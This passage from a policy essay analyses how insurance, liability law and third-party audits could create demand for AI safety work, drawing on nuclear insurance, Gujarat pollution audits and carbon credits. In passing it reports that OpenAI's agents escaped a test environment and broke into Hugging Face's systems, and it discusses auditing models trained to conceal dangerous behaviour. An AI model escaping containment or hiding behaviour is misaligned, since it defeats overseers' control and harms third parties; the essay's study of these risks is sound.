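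0.01 × $50 million ÷ 0.5 = $1 million

| Situation (invented figures) | Yearly cost without the software | Yearly cost with it | Saving | Is it worth $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $500,000 in expected damages | $250,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Same premium for every company | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | No |
| Premium based on risk | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

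If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the company has less reason to buy the software than if it were uninsured, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance helps the software's seller only if the insurer checks who uses the software and rewards them for it.

Insurers can often do more to get companies to buy safeguards by requiring them as a condition of cover than by offering a discount. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe small AI vendors that need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and need certain safeguards to get the insurance. If a hospital contract would bring in $2 million of profit, the hospital insists on insurance, and the insurer requires $300,000 of monitoring software, the vendor will buy the software even if its premium doesn't fall.

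### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A test associated with the American judge Learned Hand treats it as negligent to leave out a precaution if

cost of the precaution < cut in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a new safety product costs $6 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $10 million in expected losses each year, so by this test a developer should buy it. In practice, courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. If no other developer uses the product, a court probably won't find a developer negligent for going without it, so the developer can skip it and still expect to owe nothing.

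Once most developers have the product, the incentive reverses. A developer without it would be negligent and face $20 million a year in expected damages, while one that bought it would owe nothing. Under strict liability, the product would save $10 million a year whatever other developers did. Negligence can therefore be the better rule for a company whose product is already standard, but a startup with a new product would usually prefer strict liability.

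### The law in December 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier, for instance by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision (Riedenstein 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

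The EU's revised product liability directive is still in place and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. They must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

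Companies can't claim under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The agents were also in testing, not on the market.

In the United States, AI developers mostly face ordinary state law on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change this in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under a federal product liability law, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published technical information about their models. After Governor Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, California moved away from liability with SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

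The largest payments so far have been for harms much smaller than a catastrophe. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and a Florida jury's award of more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driving software. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public. The complaint includes claims of both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so the case could help settle which rule applies to chatbots.

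California's November 16, 2026 suit against OpenAI is closer to catastrophic risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls this a public nuisance, a legal claim that states often use against pollution and other dangers to the community. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

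Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A nuisance claim suits catastrophic risk because a state can bring one to stop a danger before it causes a disaster. If Bonta wins, the order could require OpenAI to pay for particular safety work, which would create demand for that work as directly as an audit law does. The order probably wouldn't create demand through insurance, since liability policies usually don't cover profits that a court orders a company to surrender. The case could also take years.

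### Insurers begin to exclude AI

American insurers base many policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In July 2025 ISO published forms, for use from January 2026, that let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI.

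Insurers had filed 4,078 exclusions with state regulators by July 31, 2026, and 2,369 of them were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). These figures come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, and count each state separately, so one insurer could account for dozens of filings. A filing only allows an insurer to use the exclusion. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until customers renewed their policies.

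Some large insurers sought their own AI exclusions. WR Berkley proposed to exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. Most policies still don't mention AI, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, which leaves insurers and customers to argue about coverage after a loss. American courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so insurers have a reason to write clear exclusions.

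Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once, because they normally rely on only a few having a bad year. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could cause losses for all its users at once.

An exclusion can help a safety company if businesses respond by reducing the risk they now bear themselves. Riedenstein expects this, and notes that security measures such as multi-factor authentication (logging in with a code as well as a password) became standard after insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s. But insurers spread those measures by requiring them of the customers they covered, and an insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to set safety requirements for it.

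### New insurance for AI

Other insurers and startups have begun to sell what the exclusions remove:

- HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. One of its example claims involves a chatbot whose installation instructions cause water damage.
- QBE covers some fines under the EU AI Act, but only for customers that can show they follow the act's governance rules.
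- Armilla, a Canadian startup, has sold cover through Lloyd's of London since 2025 for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. It assesses the system first.
- Cowbell introduced a policy for small firms' AI agents in November 2026 (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. It has raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

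Harbor, a San Francisco startup, goes furthest in combining safety with insurance. It raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Customers usually can't tell whether monitoring software works until something goes wrong. But Harbor has to help pay for the damage if its software misses a harmful action, so its willingness to insure a customer is some evidence that it trusts the software.

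These companies mostly insure businesses that use AI, against losses those businesses can already imagine. The insurers have little claims history to work from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that use AI hardly appear.

Frontier developers have had more trouble finding insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much coverage as it might need for its lawsuits, and says some AI companies considered setting aside investors' money instead. A developer that insures itself has no outside insurer asking about its safety work.

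### How much of a catastrophe would a policy cover?

AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents. That is a large policy for a startup selling a customer service agent. The table compares it with much bigger losses, mostly using figures from Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

| Loss | Size | Share that $50 million would cover |
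|---|---|---|
| Property damage that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53 | More than $1 billion | Less than 5% |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion | 0.5% |
| Insured losses from the September 11 attacks | $32.5 billion | 0.15% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | About $16 trillion | 0.0003% |

A policy's limit also restricts how much safety work the premium can encourage. Take the earlier example of a $200 million product that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. An insurer that would pay at most $50 million after the catastrophe would save only

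0.001 × $50 million = $50,000

a year in expected claims. If it aims to pay out half its premiums, it could offer the developer a discount of about $100,000.

Larger policies would bring a larger discount, but not one large enough to pay for the product. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, spread over several policies. With that much cover, the discount would be $40 million, a fifth of the product's price. An insurer could make the product a condition of cover, but a developer that found this too expensive would go without insurance unless the law required it.

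Existing insurance policies would not cover most catastrophes. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The ordinary insurance market therefore gives developers almost no reason to buy protection against catastrophic risk.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied how insurers handled cyberattacks, doubt that insurers can do much to make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that cyber insurers never learned to measure their customers' risk well. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had poor data, and the data they had went out of date as attackers changed methods. Insurers did not foresee a wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling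 many customers' premiums.

Cristian Trout, the main author on the other side, replies that AI is easier to test than some risks that insurers have covered. Insurers could not cause a nuclear meltdown to study it, but they can attack an AI agent thousands of times and count the failures. This is a good answer for ordinary losses such as leaked customer records, though it is weaker for catastrophes. A test might show that a model can help design a pathogen, but the insurer would still have to guess how many people would try to use it that way.

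A second problem is that cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires, which often miss how well a company has set up its defences. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers therefore tend to base premiums on a company's revenue or industry. They also found that competition discourages closer inspection, because customers can move to an insurer that asks fewer questions. A company that improves its security pays about the same as before, as in the second row of this section's first table.

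Trout says cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that crude premiums are better than none. A developer whose premium rises with the scale of its business has a reason to expand more slowly. Slower expansion might well reduce risk, but such premiums wouldn't create customers for safety companies, because a developer couldn't lower its premium by buying their products.

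The most serious objection is that an insurer pays for liability, and can sometimes reduce liability without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, insurers often provide a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers discourage investigators from recording which defences failed, because victims could use the record in court. This may save the insurer money, but without the record it is harder to learn how to prevent another attack.

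Trout accepts this objection and wants laws that require disclosure and assign liability regardless of fault, which would leave less to dispute in court. He cites workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made American employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Other changes in industry probably contributed to the decline. Factories also had enough injuries every year for insurers to see which precautions worked.

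Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could handle frequent, visible accidents well, such as self-driving car crashes, and Trout thinks the present market will fail to cover catastrophes. These views are compatible, and both sides support laws that make developers report on their safety work. They disagree mainly about whether governments should also try to build a better insurance market.

Some of the main advocates would gain from such a market. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which earns more if more companies insure their AI. He says he finished the research for the 2025 paper before he joined and that AIUC did not fund it. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, his co-authors on the opinion piece cited earlier, founded the company. Dattani also serves on the board of METR, which evaluates developers that might one day need insurance.

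### When has insurance reduced harm?

In a 2025 paper, Trout looks for common factors among cases where insurers succeeded or failed. The table compares his main conditions with the situation of frontier developers.

| Insurance has worked better with | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear and strict liability | Mostly unsettled claims under general law |
| Large policies that include catastrophes | Small policies that mostly exclude them |
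| A few large business customers | Yes, about five leading developers |
| A specialist insurer, ideally owned by its customers | Specialist startups, mostly covering ordinary losses |
| Few competing insurers | Many competitors |
| Accidents rather than crimes | Both, since people could misuse AI deliberately |

People in the insurance industry told Trout that insurers pay far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. If a single claim could bankrupt an insurer, it has to study the danger in advance rather than wait to learn from accidents.

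Having few competitors can also encourage an insurer to fund safety research, because less of the benefit goes to rivals. But under a negligence rule, though not under strict liability, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that nobody invents a better precaution, because courts might then expect every customer to adopt it.

Underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that risk-based premiums can prevent expensive accidents. Michigan paid for leak cleanups through a state fund until the 1990s, when it ended the fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent after the switch. Private insurers charged more for old or poorly built tanks, so owners had a reason to replace them. An inspector can easily record a tank's age and construction, and there were thousands of leaks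 to learn from, but nobody has equally good information about which AI models are likely to cause a catastrophe.

Trout also found that insurers cope fairly well with catastrophes they know they are covering, even when they are unsure of the odds. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. He therefore suggests requiring insurers to work through AI disaster scenarios, as US law does for terrorism.

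### Compulsory insurance

A government could create demand by making developers buy insurance, but Trout warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If every company that builds or uses AI had to carry $100 million of cover, insurers would spread their attention over thousands of customers and exclude catastrophes where the law allowed. The largest developers would use captives, insurers that they own and that have little reason to challenge their decisions.

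Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, covering only named catastrophes, with a limit of at least about $2 billion per developer. The law would forbid developers from using captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and would forbid policies from excluding dangers such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. He expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and many to refuse to sell cover above roughly $500 million.

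To fill the gap, developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Alternatively, the government could push ordinary insurers into a joint pool, which would probably charge more. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 10% of the limit, they would pay

5 × $2 billion × 0.1 = $1 billion

a year. Each developer's $200 million would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent pace. If the insurer spent a tenth of its income on inspections and safety research, that would come to $100 million a year, a substantial sum next to the earlier estimate of $4 million to $108 million for the outside safety work that existing laws require.

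This insurer could make all five developers use a safety startup's product by requiring it for cover. But it could also do the work with its own staff or engineers on loan from the developers, and a startup it turned down would have nobody else to sell to.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors because insurers wouldn't cover them. The act also directed all claims to the plant's operator and promised government money for losses above the private cover. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

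The pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants and give each a safety rating that affects its premium. Advocates want the same arrangement for AI, and it has worked in nuclear insurance for decades with very few claims from major accidents.

Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a shared industry fund. Each plant now buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, that makes

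$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The owners pay into this second layer only after an accident, so each has a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. To raise the same $15.8 billion, five developers would have to pay about $3.2 billion each. The largest could probably afford it, and they would have an even stronger reason to watch one another.

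Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have become more than ten times rarer, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit, though their effect is hard to separate from the effects of the federal regulator and the industry's inspection institute. In the 1970s, insurers seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. They expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report estimated once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers had the right order of magnitude, although there have been too few serious accidents to check this precisely.

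Price-Anderson also caps what the industry owes. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, more than ten times the American fund. For damage above the cap, operators have the same weak incentives as a judgment-proof company, and Congress would have to decide who pays. A similar cap for AI would make insurance easier to find, but would leave out the largest losses, which most concern people who worry about catastrophes.

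### Government as the last insurer

Private insurers can also leave a market suddenly. After September 11, 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects stalled because lenders wouldn't finance them without that coverage. In 2002, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism coverage and promised to pay most of the losses from a very large attack. Trout thinks an AI disaster could lead insurers to withdraw in a similar way.

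The government doesn't charge insurers in advance for this promise. If it gave AI developers the same deal, they would have no financial reason to prevent the losses it covered. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a premium based on risk and spend the money on safety. Such a premium would work like a carbon price, except that catastrophic AI risk has no agreed unit of measurement.

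A flat fee would be easier to set. The United States already charges oil companies a fixed tax per barrel to pay for cleaning up spills. A careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one, so the tax gives neither a reason to prevent spills. A similar fee on AI developers would create customers for safety companies only if the fund that collected it spent some of the money on safety work.

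## Does safety work bought to satisfy a law reduce risk?

A company that buys an audit only because it needs a certificate may prefer the cheapest auditor, or one that finds nothing wrong. Suppose two auditors each charge an AI developer $2 million. The thorough one has a 30% chance of finding a fault that would cost $20 million to fix, and the lenient one has a 5% chance. With these invented figures, the developer's expected costs are

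thorough auditor: $2 million + 0.30 × $20 million = $8 million

lenient auditor: $2 million + 0.05 × $20 million = $3 million

The lenient auditor could charge almost $5 million more and still win the work. The developer might choose the thorough auditor anyway if the fault could cost it more than $20 million, or if customers trusted that auditor's reports. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so the developer has less reason than the public to want the fault found.

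An audit law can therefore give auditors customers without making anyone safer. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, so there are no results yet for AI. Pollution audits and carbon credits have a much longer record.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

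Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an average audit, but a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and couldn't keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any who filed false reports.

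Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for the new system, and the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
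2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

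Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors.

| Result | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

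Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which assigned factories to them, so the improvement didn't depend on better auditors joining. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own.

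About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic pollution in wastewater, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also affect the estimate, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

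Honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest factories, where the regulator was most likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was only slightly too high. Many of the dirtiest factories remained above the limit even after cutting their pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

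The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory and produces benefits of $7,300. They studied it for only two years, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might have begun to collude with auditors.

### Carbon credits that passed their audits

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project claims to have removed from the air or kept out of it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. An approved outside auditor checks the project's calculations before a registry issues the credits.

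*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. These project types accounted for about a fifth of all credits issued by the main schemes. The researchers estimated that 812 million of 972 million credits did not represent real reductions, so only about 16% did. The share that did was 68% for projects that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, 25% for those preventing deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. Chinese wind farms and American forest management showed no statistically significant reductions, so the researchers counted none of their credits as real. That may be slightly too harsh, since a small benefit can be hard to detect. But even if the true overall share were twice as high, most of the credits would still not have represented real reductions.

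An auditor who checked only whether these projects had followed the rules could honestly approve many of them. Under one set of American forest rules, landowners could earn credits because their land held more carbon than the regional average, even if they had never planned to log it. Cookstove projects could estimate fuel savings from simple surveys. In one Indian trial, 40% of the households given an efficient stove also kept using the old one, and firewood use did not measurably fall. AI audits could fail in the same way if a developer writes a weak safety framework and follows it fully.

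Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, put more of the blame on auditing. Projects select and pay their auditors, who have a financial incentive and an unconscious bias to favour the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025), Giles adds that project developers, auditors, registries and buyers all gain from more credits. She counted over 100 judgements by the auditors in a single audit, which left plenty of room for bias towards the client. Verra, the largest registry for voluntary credits, replied that the study's sources do not treat auditing as the fundamental problem. Probst and colleagues' explanation partly supports this reply, since they emphasise rules that let projects choose favourable methods and data,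 though Verra is responsible for many of those rules.

Controversy over poor credits also contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023. After a similar scandal in AI, auditors could lose the customers who buy by choice, such as hospitals that want reassurance about a chatbot. Developers would keep buying audits if the law required them, even if nobody believed the reports any more.

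### Who should choose and pay an AI auditor?

Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, AI developers would choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this with the credit ratings that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities shopped for high ratings, and agencies competed by being lenient. Supporters of independent verification organisations want the government to revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil replies that the government would need expertise to catch them, and that the reason for using private verifiers was that it supposedly lacked that expertise.

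This objection is too strong, because checking some of an auditor's work is much easier than doing all of it. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the readings helped get auditors to report the rest more honestly. A government would still need some experts of its own, but not enough to audit every developer.

Weil would rather have insurers do the checking. His example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to test and rate cars. Nearly every state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian and want to know which cars are good at avoiding this. If AI developers had to buy liability insurance, an insurer could employ safety specialists or hire an outside evaluator. The evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and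 check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge the AI models itself.

Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products, began in a similar way. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works, despite the same apparent conflict of interest, because a toaster usually endangers the people who buy it, so they look for the safety mark. An AI developer's customers have less reason to care about an attack on somebody else.

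Weil concedes that his plan does not solve the problem of extreme catastrophes. If the damage would bankrupt the insurer anyway, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some government oversight of the largest dangers. He also argues that better security, containment and monitoring would prevent both ordinary claims and catastrophes. This argument is convincing for AI agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, but less so for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because an insurer worried about hacking claims has little reason to test for that.

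The opposing proposal relies on competition between licensed verifiers. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. He argues that technical rules written into law would soon be out of date, while private verifiers could change their methods as AI changes and recruit people from AI companies and the insurance industry. Verifiers would want a good reputation, and the Commerce Department could revoke the licences of those that did biased or shoddy work.

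King expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer can want a fast, competent and cheap verifier without wanting a strict audit. In Gujarat, price competition pushed audit fees below the cost of doing the work, and the threat of losing a certificate did not keep auditors honest. Reputation did have some value there, since Duflo and colleagues cite evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices. The FRONTIER Act also guards against client pressure by requiring a verifier to send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot read it first and ask for a more favorable version.

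A state could also copy the Gujarat system directly. Suppose five developers each paid $3.6 million a year into a public fund. The state would assign each developer an auditor for a fixed fee of $3 million and spend the other $600,000 having a second team repeat a fifth of the work. The whole scheme would cost

5 × ($3 million + $0.6 million) = $18 million

a year, which is small next to the developers' revenue. An auditor would need time to learn how a large AI company works, so assignments might have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for other complicated businesses. Developers would also have to let two outside teams see sensitive material. For investors, the drawback is that a startup couldn't win clients with a better service unless the state gave more work, or higher pay, to accurate auditors.

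### What can an audit check?

Even an honest auditor may be assessing something that has little to do with catastrophic risk. The measures described earlier require different kinds of judgement.

| Question | What the auditor examines | Who would have to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its own plan? | Records, internal controls, staff accounts | Auditors in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act |
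| Is the plan adequate? | Whether the safeguards are strong enough for the risks | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
| Is the model dangerous? | The model's abilities and behaviour in tests | Evaluators under the EU code and the Massachusetts provision |

King compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether it answers the question, and thinks it is efficient to judge only the very largest developers more closely.

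A compliance audit can still catch serious mistakes. If OpenAI had committed in its framework to monitoring every test, an auditor could have noticed that monitoring was missing from the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without that commitment, OpenAI would have passed the audit even though it didn't monitor those evaluations.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine whole companies, because tests of a single model can mislead. A developer may have unreleased models, special versions for large customers and internal tools with fewer restrictions than its public product. It might change a safety filter the day after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model easy to steal. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors are from organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo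 Research and Transluce. They have an interest in demand for auditing, but they are frank about what auditors cannot yet do.

The paper sets out four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first examples.
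- At level 2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the company. This is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Higher levels require access to models' internals, training methods, staff and records of how the company uses its computers. If a developer can't account for some of its computing power, for example, it may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Brundage and colleagues also want each report to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change. A yearly audit could otherwise be out of date within weeks.

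An audit bought today can therefore find carelessness or a missing safeguard, but a good result can't prove that the developer isn't hiding anything important. Auditors don't yet know how to provide level 4, and a law requiring it wouldn't immediately change that.

### Tests that do not exist yet

Khan's review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules raises the same problem. OpenAI wants yearly audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks. Khan notes that such an audit wouldn't check whether a developer's public report was complete or whether the developer had good reasons for what it removed. More ambitious assessments would need methods that don't exist. Researchers have no measure of loss of control, and Khan points out that they lack agreed methods even for judging whether a model is dangerously good at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons.

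Definitions can take years as well. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents counted. Khan also worries about who will write the tests for AI. OpenAI wants the government to develop them with the companies being tested, which would give those companies a say in what counts as dangerous. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests were ready, neither could be in force for a time.

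AI regulators can learn only so much from Gujarat. An engineer there could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second team could similarly confirm that an AI evaluator ran a test and reported the score correctly, but it would have no instrument to check whether the test measured the danger of losing control of an AI.

### Would steady demand pay for better tests?

Supporters of audit laws can answer that good tests don't exist partly because nobody has had to buy them. An auditor whose clients return every year can hire researchers and spread the cost of a new test over many audits. On this view, fees from the first audits, which may be poor, fund better ones later.

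The current laws would not pay for much research. The earlier estimate put the outside safety work they require at between $4 million and $108 million a year. If auditors spent a tenth of that on new methods, they would have

0.1 × $4 million = $0.4 million to 0.1 × $108 million = $10.8 million

a year. At the invented rate of $1 million per person used earlier, even the higher figure would employ only about eleven researchers. An auditor also has little reason to develop a test that finds more faults if clients can leave for a rival with an easier one.

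Gujarat's auditors had steady demand for 13 years before the experiment, but the regulator considered their reports useless for enforcement. The reports improved when the researchers changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. This is evidence about what makes auditors report honestly. They already had good ways to measure pollution, so the experiment can't show whether steady demand leads people to invent new ones.

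Carbon credits are a closer comparison, because measuring a project's effect means estimating what would have happened without it. Some better methods did appear. One cookstove standard required projects to meter fuel or stove use directly, and Probst and colleagues rate it as the least likely to exaggerate savings. But projects could choose other standards that relied on surveys, so not all of them used the better method.

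Forest projects show slower progress. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues compared the claims of 44 projects with independent estimates. Most of the projects (36) did reduce deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much benefit as the evidence justified. Newer rules stop projects from choosing their own comparison forests, and give the analysis to organisations that don't earn more when more credits are issued. Academic researchers produced much of the evidence against the old methods, while paid auditors had been approving credits under them. Swinfield and colleagues welcome the changes but think they are insufficient, because the new rules still rely on predictions of deforestation instead of measuring it afterwards in comparable forests.

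Car safety supports the argument better. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Eight of the first eleven models it tested, all luxury or near-luxury cars, received one of its two lowest ratings, and manufacturers later redesigned many of their cars. The institute could afford to develop a harder test because insurers fund it, and carmakers could not switch to an easier tester. It could also learn from real crashes, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

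The evidence therefore supports paying for better tests when the testers' income does not depend on pleasing the company they test, but not relying on audit fees alone to produce them. Brundage and colleagues likewise ask philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the research needed for levels 3 and 4. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms.

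Such a body would need a way to tell a good AI auditor from a bad one without waiting for a disaster. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the body could give auditors a model it had trained to conceal a dangerous behaviour, and pay more to those who found it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding them wouldn't prove that an auditor could catch a real threat. But an auditor who regularly missed them would have trouble defending its other reports, and a startup with a better test could use them to show that its test was better.

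## What can funders do while buyers are missing?

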